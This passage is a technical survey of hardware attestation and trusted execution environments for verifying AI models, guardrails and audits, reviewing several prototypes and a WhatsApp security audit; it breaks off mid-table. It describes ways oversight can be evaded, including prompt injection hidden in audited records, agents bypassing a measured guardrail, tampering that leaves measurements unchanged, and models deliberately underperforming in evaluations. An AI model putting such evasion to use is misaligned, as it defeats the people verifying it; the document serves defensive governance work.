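The researchers report overhead as a share of total time, which makes large slowdowns look smaller. A single prompt with a reported overhead of 66% took almost three times as long, rather than two-thirds longer. They also put the overhead of common operations below 11%, but the MMLU test and the chat session both slightly exceed that, even as a share of total time.

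Hashing Llama's 15 GB of weights accounted for almost all the extra time for inference. It took about 27 seconds whether the model then answered one prompt or 50, while producing the CPU and GPU evidence took less than a second.

A real service would hash the weights once and reuse the result. Duddu and He (2026) did this in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, using a server with the same specifications. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds at start-up for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a question-answering test, the remaining hashing and attestation added 0.07–0.13% to the running time.

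They reduced the overhead further, to 0.003–0.005%, by creating a signing key inside the VM. The CPU attests to the key once, and the program then uses it to sign later results. This makes the evidence more dependent on software, because the verifier has to trust the program to protect the key and to keep using the weights it hashed at start-up.

When the data is on disk, the added time depends on the number of records. The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with it. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record. Preparing a dataset takes only about four milliseconds per record, and there PAL\*M increased the total time by 60%. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by 47% in one test. However, its running time depends on the data and could leak information about it, so it suits only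 public datasets.

These experiments were small. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and trained in about seven hours on one GPU. BookCorpus took up less than 3 GB in memory, so the disk test only imitated the situation the multiset hash is meant for.

### When the model doesn't fit

PAL\*M assumes that the model's weights fit into the memory of one GPU, which is 94 GB on the prototype's H100. For larger models, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest quantising the weights or hashing them piece by piece from disk. They leave training across many machines to future work.

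*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that avoids the memory limit by checking samples of the work afterwards. The provider publishes a hash of the base model, then fine-tunes or runs it on ordinary hardware without confidential mode. AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and, for training, a few steps. The provider saves the intermediate results at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the client.

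The client later picks some blocks at random. A CPU enclave on the provider's side recomputes them with the real weights and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Neighbouring blocks must have matching values where they meet, so the provider can't present unrelated pieces as one computation.

Random checks give only statistical assurance. If a provider falsified 1% of the blocks, checking 100 at random would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and checking 300 would have about a 95% chance. A single altered block in a long training run could easily escape detection. The evidence also no longer identifies the GPU that did the work, because no GPU signs anything.

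### What PAL\*M's formal proof assumes

PAL\*M's experiments measured speed and memory use but did not test any attacks. The evidence for its security is a formal model, or simplified description, of the protocol, which the researchers checked with Tamarin. This program searches through everything an attacker could do in the model. Here the attacker controls the hypervisor, the disk and the network, and can read, change or replay any message that crosses them.

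Under those conditions, Tamarin confirmed that the verifier accepts a report only if the host installed the VM image named in the report, Intel's enclave checked the report before signing it, and the output is the result of the stated operation on the stated inputs. For data on disk, the proof also assumes that two different sequences of records can't share a multiset hash, which the researchers argued separately by hand.

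The conclusion depends on these assumptions:

- Intel's processor and TDX module and Nvidia's H100 work correctly, and their secret keys stay secret.
- Nobody uses side channels, such as timing or power use, to extract those keys.
- Nobody attacks the hardware physically, for example by tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU.
- The VM and the GPU form a single trusted unit.

PAL\*M justifies the last assumption by saying that the VM and GPU agree on their session keys before the VM launches. On an H100, however, the driver opens that session after launch, when it loads inside the VM. The Tamarin model therefore leaves out the step that joins the VM and GPU, where an owner with two servers might try to pass off one machine's GPU as another's. PAL\*M does have a sensible defence, since its measured program collects the GPU's evidence itself, but that defence was not tested in Tamarin.

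These assumptions suit a cloud customer better than an inspector facing a hostile chip owner. Denial of service is also out of scope, so the proof doesn't help if an owner stops producing reports and blames a fault.

### How a weights hash can mislead

An inspector who never sees the weights can't compute their hash, so the reference value has to come from someone who has the file, often the developer. Imamura points out that the inspector then learns only that something with this hash is running.

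A model's hash may fail to match for a legitimate reason. For example, a company may test a model at 16-bit precision and serve a 4-bit copy to save memory. The copy has a completely different hash, so the hashes can't show that the two are related. PAL\*M's quantisation report can link them, but it doesn't show that the copy behaves like the original. If the approval depended on a safety test, the inspector may want the company to repeat the test on the copy.

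The opposite error is more dangerous because the hash matches even though the model is different. Gloria Z warns that this can happen if software computes the hash too early in the loading process. For example, a program might hash the original file and then convert the weights to lower precision on their way to the GPU. The report would contain the original file's hash, although the GPU would be running a different model. Any other change after the hashing step would also go undetected.

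A loosely specified hashing scheme can also give two models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is sound. Gloria Z gives the example of a scheme that doesn't fix the order of the values, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the model's architecture. Consider two tiny models, each with four weights:

- Model 1 has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Reading row by row gives 1, 2, 3, 4.
- Model 2 has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). Reading column by column also gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

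If the scheme allows either reading, both models can produce the same hash, even though for the input (1, 0) the first model returns (1, 3) and the second returns (1, 2). A sound scheme must fix the name, shape, number format and order of every block of weights.

Weights also only partly determine a model's answer. A small add-on called an adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original file, and so can hidden instructions placed before the user's prompt. An inspector who checks only the base model's hash would miss both. Duddu and He include them in their evidence.

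Even a complete and correct hash describes the model only at the moment it was measured. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis that covers PAL\*M, notes that an attacker could later load a malicious version of the model or corrupt the weights in memory. The thesis proposes EVOLVE, which adds a monitor to the VM to track how the program uses memory while it runs. It tests EVOLVE on a program that routes requests between classifiers, which is very different from a large language model on a GPU.

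Finally, a hash contains no information about what a model can do. An attested evaluation can partly address this by tying a test score to the hash. PAL\*M did this with MMLU and a translation test. Imamura proposes the same for a model's resistance to malicious prompts, but the prototype only ran a security scanner on Python code inside SGX.

The score then applies to any server that reports the same hash, but it is only as informative as the test behind it. Developers can also run many tests and submit only the best results, since each report covers a single test. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to prescribe the tests and their settings rather than let developers choose which reports to send.

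## How can it show that a policy was followed?

Attestation can help show that a company followed a rule only if someone has turned the rule into software that the hardware measures. For example, a rule might require an AI company to block requests for weapons instructions, check users' ages and keep a log for auditors. The processor cannot check whether the company does any of this, and it would also sign the hash of a program with no filter.

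Some rules are easier to turn into software than others. "Every request passes through version 3 of this filter" already describes what the code must do, but someone has to choose a filter as a proxy for a rule like "The model must not help anyone build a weapon."

### Putting the rule inside the measured program

Gloria Z suggests enforcing rules in the software that handles requests, so that nobody has to read users' conversations to confirm compliance. With a safety filter, this could work as follows:

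1. The developer writes a wrapper, a program that provides the only route to the model. It filters each request, passes permitted ones to the model, filters the answer and adds an entry to a log.
2. The inspector reads the wrapper and its settings, looks for ways around the filter and records the reference value of the finished image.
3. The server starts the image in a confidential VM, and the inspector checks its attestation against that value.
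4. For a single answer, the wrapper can add a hash of the request and answer, so a user can confirm that the answer came through the wrapper.

If the developer removes the filter or changes a setting stored in the image, the measurement changes and step 3 fails. An age check can work the same way. The wrapper could require a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity service, which would not reveal who the user is. Gloria Z also suggests sending flagged conversations to a second confidential system, which would make moderation decisions under its own measured rules.

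### Withholding the weights from unapproved software

A measured filter doesn't stop the operator from starting a different image on another server. Conditional key release makes that image useless by denying it the model:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key service that the operator doesn't control.
2. The server starts the approved image. Software in the VM creates a key pair and obtains a report containing its public key and a nonce from the key service.
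3. The key service checks the report, along with the GPU's evidence, against a list of approved measurements.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key and sends it over.
5. The VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Gloria Z warns that if the VM loads weights or accepts users' data before anyone has approved its report, sensitive data will be on a machine that nobody has checked.

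Key release suits a model owner who uses someone else's servers, because the server operator has no other copy of the weights. A developer that runs its own model has its own copy and can load it on a different server without the filter. Giving the key to a regulator would constrain that developer only if it had destroyed every unencrypted copy, and there is no way to confirm that with a chip.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

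In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a measured filter, or guardrail, for AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks). Someone who chats with a stranger's agent on Telegram can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's instructions. The wrapper and guardrail are therefore public and measured, and the developer loads the private agent afterwards. The user can ask for a signed report that ties an answer to the wrapper.

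The prototype ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's own type of TEE, on an ordinary cloud server, with no GPU inside the protected boundary. The enclave contained the guardrail code and the agent software, OpenClaw. All the AI models ran elsewhere, including GPT-5.1, which powered the agent, and Llama Guard 3, which screened its messages. The evidence can therefore show which outside service the wrapper called, but not which weights that service used. Amazon also signs the reports, so the user has to trust Amazon.

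| Task | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answering ToxicChat prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact-check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answering FacTool-KBQA questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Jin and colleagues give an average delay of 34%, but the mean of the four figures is about 30%.

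The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the comparison machine, which cost $0.0104 an hour. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep its whole system in memory. Neither price includes the GPUs that ran the models, so the ratio doesn't indicate how much attesting a whole model service would cost.

The researchers also simulated cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail in ten trials, altered the attestation in 100, and altered the answer in another 100. The verifier detected every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but the researchers didn't try to break into the enclave or get the guardrail to approve something harmful.

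Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A malicious developer can also test harmful content against a copy of the public guardrail until some gets through, then present that content with a valid proof.

The private agent is another weak point, because the hardware doesn't measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code. They also want verifiers to insist on a well-tested guardrail, since a developer could otherwise choose a poor one and still prove that it ran.

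### Auditor in a box

A filter that examines one message at a time can miss a dangerous project spread over dozens of innocent-looking questions. To find it, someone has to search stored conversations, but business customers often demand that an AI laboratory keep none. *Auditor in a box* proposes letting an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and inspect, search the records inside a TEE. The "box" is the TEE and the software in it:

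1. The laboratory and the customer sign a plan that sets out which questions the laboratory may ask and what the answers may contain.
2. The box creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. Only the same program on the same chip can recover the private key.
3. The laboratory encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores it in that form.
4. When the laboratory wants to ask something, it submits the question, the signed plan and the encrypted records. The box rejects any question outside the plan.
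5. The box decrypts the records internally, has the model answer the question and releases only the agreed output.

An outside auditor could use the same method to examine the laboratory, for example by asking whether it had trained a model on personal data. The plan can limit the output to a single yes or no. Ordinary code enforces that limit, so even a tricked model could leak at most one bit per run, or 52 bits a year if the check ran weekly.

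Attestation can't guarantee that the model will judge the records correctly. Because the model's weights are public, a dishonest laboratory could test a prompt injection in advance, hiding text in the records that the model treats as an instruction. *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random from several models and letting each side add a secret detector. A party that the model wrongly flags could appeal by correcting the data or proposing a second question, and a public ledger would expose anyone who kept trying until something worked.

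The team built a web service and a command-line tool that run the whole procedure in a confidential VM hosted by Tinfoil. In the example, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional laboratory called OpenBrain may ask only what share of them are about work. The VM releases totals but no message text.

This demonstrates the procedure, but it isn't yet a secure audit tool. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, a restart may erase the plans, and it hasn't been tested against a determined attacker. The post doesn't specify whether a GPU was inside the protected boundary, and it reports no GPU attestation. One may have been, since Tinfoil states that all the models it hosts run on GPUs in confidential mode.

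The box also depends on the laboratory to submit the real records and delete any readable copies. For outside audits, the proposed safeguard is a human auditor with access to the laboratory's systems who returns periodically to check that the box is still connected to the right data.

Tinfoil (2026) describes a similar arrangement for testing models, developed with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The auditor supplies a test, the laboratory supplies its weights, and only the results of the agreed test leave the enclave.

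### What the WhatsApp audit found

Each of these designs fails if something outside the measurement can change how the program behaves. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI models to summarise users' private messages and runs in confidential VMs on AMD processors, some of them with Nvidia H100s. It had several flaws of this kind before its launch.

Meta, WhatsApp's owner, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review Private Processing. In February 2025 the firm put six consultants on the review, with access to the source code and running machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of high severity.

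One involved environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. The VM read some of them from a disk that the host supplied and the hardware didn't measure. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have set it, put malicious code on the same disk and taken over the service. The VM's measurement would have stayed the same, so users' phones would have accepted its report. In a system built to enforce a safety rule, the same trick could switch off the filter.

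Another gap was in the tables that the host supplies to tell a VM what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The auditors made a table describing a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into the VM's memory, and again the measurement didn't change.

| Weak point | What an insider could have done | Status in August 2025 |
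|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment file | Run malicious code in the service | Fixed: the VM accepts only certain variables and restricts their contents |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | Read or change the VM's memory | Fixed: the measurement covers the tables' expected hash |
| Model files in a format that can contain programs | Hide code in a model | Fixed: new software doesn't load that format |
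| GPU attestation not checked | Substitute a fake GPU that copies the data | Fixed: the VM checks the GPU before the service starts |
| File names missing from the hash of prompts and models | Make the service use the wrong prompt | Not fixed |

The GPU problem shows how easily a system can use confidential mode without benefiting from it. The VM switched the mode on but never requested the GPU's signed report, so a fake device could have posed as a protected H100, recorded the data and passed the work to a real GPU in ordinary mode.

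The hash covered the contents of the files but not their names. Hess and colleagues rated this as low severity, but it could matter more to an inspector. If a folder contained one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, someone could swap the file names so that the service used the wrong prompt for long conversations, and the hash would still match. Meta replied that these files couldn't run code, which addresses the main privacy concern. But a developer may put a safety rule in a prompt, and swapping the prompt could then remove the rule.

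Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. The other eight were of low or informational severity. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built and deployed the system rather than to TEEs themselves, and expects other teams to make similar mistakes. It advises developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile. An inspector therefore needs to know everything the host can pass to the VM, as well as the VM's hash.

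### What happens after start-up

Modern AI services load some files after the VM has started. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how software in the measured image checks each of these files (applications, models and prompts) against an entry in a public log and includes the result in later attestations. This covers much more than the launch measurement, but it depends on software that an attacker might compromise. Hess and colleagues warned that an application that gained control of the VM could make it report false measurements.

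A fresh nonce shows that a report is recent, but the measurement in it may still date from launch. If someone takes over the operating system at noon, a correctly signed report requested at one o'clock can still contain that morning's launch measurement. The filter's code may also be present but no longer in use.

Meta tries to make such a takeover harder and to limit how long it lasts. It removes unnecessary services from the VM, keeps no users' messages there after a session and reboots the machines regularly. Each new session gets a fresh attestation. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours so that the operator can't keep using an old list. The VM needs a trustworthy clock to check the expiry, so it combines a protected timer in the AMD processor with authenticated network time.

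These measures suit a service that is meant to keep no records of its activity. But a rule that limits each user's weekly requests, or requires a complete audit log, needs records that survive a reboot. The VM has to send them elsewhere, and an operator who cuts the power or the network at the right moment may be able to stop the latest entries from being saved. Key release has a similar limitation, because withdrawing approval doesn't remove a key that a running VM already has.

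### What customers can buy

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in September, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered Nvidia GPU attestation through the interface customers use to call a model. Google and Amazon sold confidential machines separately, but customers couldn't use these to get proof of how Vertex AI or Bedrock had produced an answer. All four offered output filtering, so a customer could have a filter without any hardware evidence that it had run.

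The survey used vendor documents from 22 May 2026, and the companies may have changed their products since. Ansari expected attested inference to be feasible within two to three years and blamed the delay on companies' product decisions, not missing technology. That estimate assumes the company cooperates. Ansari rated none of the survey's 20 governance mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to evade the rules.

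Some smaller providers already sell services that the large ones don't. Tinfoil, for example, offers open-weight models on GPUs in confidential mode and also accepts customers' own models, but it doesn't support closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. WhatsApp checks attestations automatically, but only for Meta's own AI features.

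## What did the first governance prototypes show?

Researchers started building governance tools on TEEs before most of them could rent a GPU with a confidential mode. Microsoft opened its confidential cloud machines with H100s to all customers only on 24 September 2024 (Hande, *General Availability*, 2024). Chantasantitam and colleagues later ran PAL\*M on an H100. Of five other projects between 2023 and 2026, only a pilot led by the non-profit OpenMined reported using a GPU in confidential mode.

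### AIGovTool: lending a model without giving it away

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris start-up, published AIGovTool on 30 November 2023. It concerns an AI company that lends its model to a customer who wants to run it on their own server, where the customer could normally copy the weights and use them without limit.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* calls the company the custodian and the customer the borrower. The custodian wants to keep the weights hidden, get a reliable count of how much the borrower uses the model, and have an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The loan works like this:

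1. The custodian supplies a server program that runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's side. The program contains no model yet.
2. The custodian sets a quota of queries and starts its own server.
3. The enclave contacts that server and sends an attestation. The custodian checks that the enclave is running the right code.
4. The two sides set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and the custodian sends the model over it.
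5. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some quota left.
6. When the quota runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian agrees or refuses.

The off-switch needs no extra mechanism, because the enclave stops answering if the custodian shuts down the server that approves its requests. The borrower can't get around this by cutting the network cable, since that also blocks approval. As with conditional key release, this works only because the borrower never had a readable copy of the weights.

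The demonstration used only a CPU, a third-generation Intel Xeon, to run COVIDNet, a small network for detecting signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A query quota suits this model because every X-ray takes about the same amount of computing. With a language model, one query may take a thousand times as much computing as another, so the custodian would have to count tokens instead.

AIGovTool addressed a difficult case, since the borrower has the machine in its own building and a motive to steal the model. But the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the prototype isn't necessarily ready for deployment, partly because CPUs are slow and some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. The same article describes a hypothetical in which the United States leases advanced models to allied countries this way. An allied government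 would have far more resources for a hardware attack than an ordinary business customer.

AIGovTool did not run on a GPU later either, as far as its public code shows. Millet wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that it ran only on SGX and that Mithril planned a GPU version for the end of 2024. The project's public record, Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), shows no code changes between the day of the announcement and April 2025. The security firm Quarkslab had found no vulnerabilities in BlindAI, the software underneath AIGovTool, but its audit did not cover the quota and off-switch that AIGovTool added.

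### AICert: tying a model to its training

The same two organisations announced a second project, AICert, on 23 July 2024, which deals with where a model's weights came from. The year before, Mithril had shown how someone could edit an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation without the change showing up on standard benchmarks. Publishing the training code and data doesn't prove where the weights came from. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that training the same model twice usually gives different weights, so nobody can check a developer's account by repeating the run.

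AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM keeps measurements in a set of registers and signs them on request. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the procedure:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine from a fixed image, and the TPM records the firmware and operating system as they load.
2. AICert hashes the inputs, including the base model and the dataset, into one register.
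3. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
4. It hashes the finished weights into another register.
5. It requests a signed copy of all the registers from the cloud provider and turns this into a certificate.

During step 3, the training software has no outside connection, so it can't fetch a different model or extra data. The sample run in the instructions for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a small public set of example instructions.

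AICert used a GPU only for computation. The default machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud had an Nvidia A100, which predates confidential mode. The project's documentation pages still list GPU support as "coming soon", but the instructions require a machine with a GPU. The GPU did not sign anything, so the certificate contains no hardware evidence of which GPU did the work or how it was set up.

The TPM was virtual, supplied as software by the cloud provider's hypervisor, rather than a physical chip. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet points out that this arrangement doesn't encrypt memory, so the hypervisor can read it, and recommends it only to people who trust the cloud provider. That trust may be reasonable for a small developer on Azure, since Microsoft has little reason to forge a certificate for the developer's model. But a large AI company with its own data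 centre would control the hypervisor and could make the virtual TPM sign anything.

The certificate also gives the amount of computing used, which matters to regulators because some AI rules apply above a computing threshold. AICert takes this figure from the training software. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes this method as more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the running time. That is probably true if the developer is honest, but nothing from the GPU confirms the software's count.

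According to its technical documentation, AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and someone else has to inspect both. Aguirre and Millet go too far when they write that a verifier can use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off). If a dataset contains a backdoor, the certificate will just contain that dataset's hash. A backdoor in the base model would also go undetected, since AICert covers fine-tuning and not the original training.

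When AICert was announced, it handled only public data, and no outsider had audited it. Its developers planned to add support for Azure's confidential GPUs next. As of May 2025, the public code had last been updated in June 2024. RAND's security guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, nonetheless lists AICert among off-the-shelf tools, but notes that as of August 2025 it was still under development and unfit for production.

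### The OpenMined pilot: two organisations, one GPU

In 2024 OpenMined tried out a confidential GPU with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An evaluator such as the institute wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes how both could contribute to one test without revealing the questions or the weights to each other.

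Each organisation ran a server that held its confidential asset and a made-up copy in the same format. A third machine, on Azure, combined an AMD processor running SEV-SNP with an H100 in confidential mode. The test went as follows:

1. A researcher wrote the evaluation code and tried it out on the made-up copies.
2. The researcher submitted the code along with policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the code would run.
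3. Both organisations reviewed the code and policies, could check the machine's attestation for themselves, and signed their approval.
4. Their servers sent the real assets to the confidential machine over encrypted connections, and the machine ran the code.
5. The researcher alone received the result, and the machine shut down and removed the remaining data.

The "real" assets were public stand-ins. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, replaced the institute's tests.

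The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so, 96% of the total, writing, reviewing and approving the code. Trask and colleagues treat this as the main result and suggest future research on shortening the human part.

Coordination may well be the bottleneck, but we can infer little about a serious evaluation from the 96% figure. A model as small as GPT-2 could hardly take long to answer five questions. If a test of a large model ran for ten hours, the same 27 minutes would be about 4% of the total. People would probably also need more than 27 minutes, because reviewers with real secrets to protect would read the code more carefully, and lawyers might want to read it too. Trask and colleagues also list the time each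 party needed to collect approvals for the pilot as something to measure, but they don't report it separately.

Participants complained about too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The padlock works because browser makers do the checking for everyone. A treaty body that wanted an equivalent for attestation would have to find someone all its members trusted to do the checking.

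The pilot relied on Microsoft's and Nvidia's services to check the attestations, and nobody tried to attack it. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter a great deal to Anthropic for its own models. Trask and colleagues also warn that on a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model.

The pilot demonstrated privacy-preserving verification for AI once, between two willing organisations, on one GPU, with stand-ins for everything confidential. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites the pilot as evidence that such verification is "already possible", which is true only in this limited sense. The pilot also produced nothing the public could check. Even if it had used a real Anthropic model, a user of Claude could not have told whether the model that answered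 was the one the institute had tested.

### Attestable Audits: from the test to the user

A group at the University of Cambridge designed a system to close that gap. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, published in June 2025, use three steps, each in its own TEE:

1. *Prepare.* This step is optional. The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a smaller, quantised copy. The TEE hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that one came from the other.
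2. *Audit.* The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test, releases a single overall score and publishes an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. *Use.* A third TEE downloads these attestations and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Each user then receives, along with the answer, a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

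The attestations go into a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit without detection. A user who gets a harmful answer can later show it to a regulator, with proof of which audited model produced it.

The audit step runs the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the TEE, so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the measurements. However, the pseudocode in the appendix mistakenly has the TEE sign only the hashes of the model and the test, not the score. An implementation would have to sign the score too, or someone could publish a better score alongside a genuine signature.

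The optional first step creates a larger problem, because it lets a developer have the small copy audited and then serve the full model with the copy's score. Schnabl and colleagues consider the copy a valid approximation, but in their own tests the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%. A regulator with a pass mark of 55% would have failed the first and passed the second. The two runs also used different context lengths, which may explain part of the gap.

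#### A test without a confidential GPU

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves and did all its attested work on a CPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits to fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarising task and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers. They repeated this without an enclave on two CPU machines and an Nvidia L40S GPU. The GPU ran without confidential protection and used a 16-bit version of the model.

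| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 8 CPU cores | Ordinary L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The GPU was about 110 times as fast as the enclave. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so writing 500 of them would take the enclave almost three hours and the GPU about a minute and a half.

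The introduction to the paper puts the cost at "2.2×" that of a CPU and "21.7×" that of a GPU. Readers will naturally take both figures to describe the enclave, but the prices in the table don't support this:

- Enclave compared with an ordinary CPU: 5.80 ÷ 2.61 ≈ 2.2
- Ordinary CPU compared with a GPU: 2.61 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 21.7
- Enclave compared with a GPU: 5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48

The 21.7 figure therefore excludes the enclave. Multiplying the first two figures gives the third, so an attested answer cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one from the GPU.

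Attestation itself accounts for very little of that price gap. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine. Its price per token more than doubled because the enclave used four of the rented machine's eight cores, but the customer paid for all eight. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model on a CPU, which few companies would do for a large service.

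Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead of about five times. That looks too pessimistic for a model that fits on one GPU, because most tests of confidential mode have found much smaller slowdowns. No one has yet built and measured their design on that hardware, though PAL\*M has since attested a similar evaluation on an H100.

The enclave doesn't seem to have distorted the test scores. With 500 questions, chance can easily move an accuracy figure by two percentage points in either direction, and the three CPU runs differ by about as much as one would expect. So the protocol can return a sound benchmark result, but it can't detect models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, which Schnabl and colleagues mention. Such a model would still get a valid attestation for its misleading score.

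As with Proof-of-Guardrail, users have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' TEEs so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. That would help two governments that trust different chip makers. But every additional TEE needs its own copy of the weights and the secret questions, and a flaw in any one TEE could expose both.

### Cove: building audits from reusable steps

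AIGovTool, the OpenMined pilot and Attestable Audits each used a protocol designed for a specific set of parties. If a regulator wanted to add a second auditor, or to keep the scoring program secret as well as the questions, someone would have to work out the chain of trust again. *Cove* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a framework for building such audits from standard attested steps.

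Suppose a laboratory owns a model's weights, an institute owns the test questions and a third organisation owns the grading program. They could produce a score in two attested steps without showing each other their files. The first step would run the model on the questions and hash the answers, and the second would grade those answers. A verifier would need reference values for the software in both steps, and would accept the score only if the output hash in the first report matched the input hash in the second.

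*Cove* describes three uses of increasing complexity. In the simplest, a user gets an answer with proof that the model behind it has a certain tested capability. The second is a confidential benchmark much like the Cambridge audit. In the third, "bilateral capability verification", two parties would check each other's models. This third use is closest to what rival states would need, but the demonstration covers only the confidential benchmark.

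The demonstration ran on Intel TDX, and the abstract mentions no GPU. It depended on dstack, Phala's open-source software for running programs in confidential VMs. Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity reviewed parts of dstack in May and June 2025, and Phala promptly addressed the problems they found. The review gives some assurance about dstack, but not about Cove's own code. A mistake in a framework shared by many audits would affect all of them.

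None of these five projects attested a frontier model, although a separate test in 2026 involved Google's Gemini. The table lists the projects in order of publication.

| Prototype | Hardware behind the evidence | GPU | What ran | What the evidence covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool, 2023 | Intel SGX | None | COVIDNet | The program guarding a borrowed model | Protection from known hardware attacks |
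| AICert, 2024 | Virtual TPM on Azure | Ordinary A100, not attested | TinyLlama fine-tuning, as a sample | Inputs and outputs of a fine-tuning run | Any check on the cloud provider |
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | H100 in confidential mode | GPT-2 on five questions | The machine and the code that both sides approved | Real secrets, and evidence for users |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | AWS Nitro Enclaves | None in the enclave | 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks | The model, the test and the score | Confidential GPUs and large models |
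| Cove, 2026 | Intel TDX | None mentioned | A confidential benchmark | Linked steps by several parties | A demonstration of mutual checks |

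## What did the 2026 test of Google's Gemini show?

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its commercial models without seeing its weights, using questions that Google couldn't see. OpenMined's 2024 pilot had tried the same arrangement with GPT-2 and five public questions, but this time both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that neither side sees the other's confidential material.

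| Participant | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
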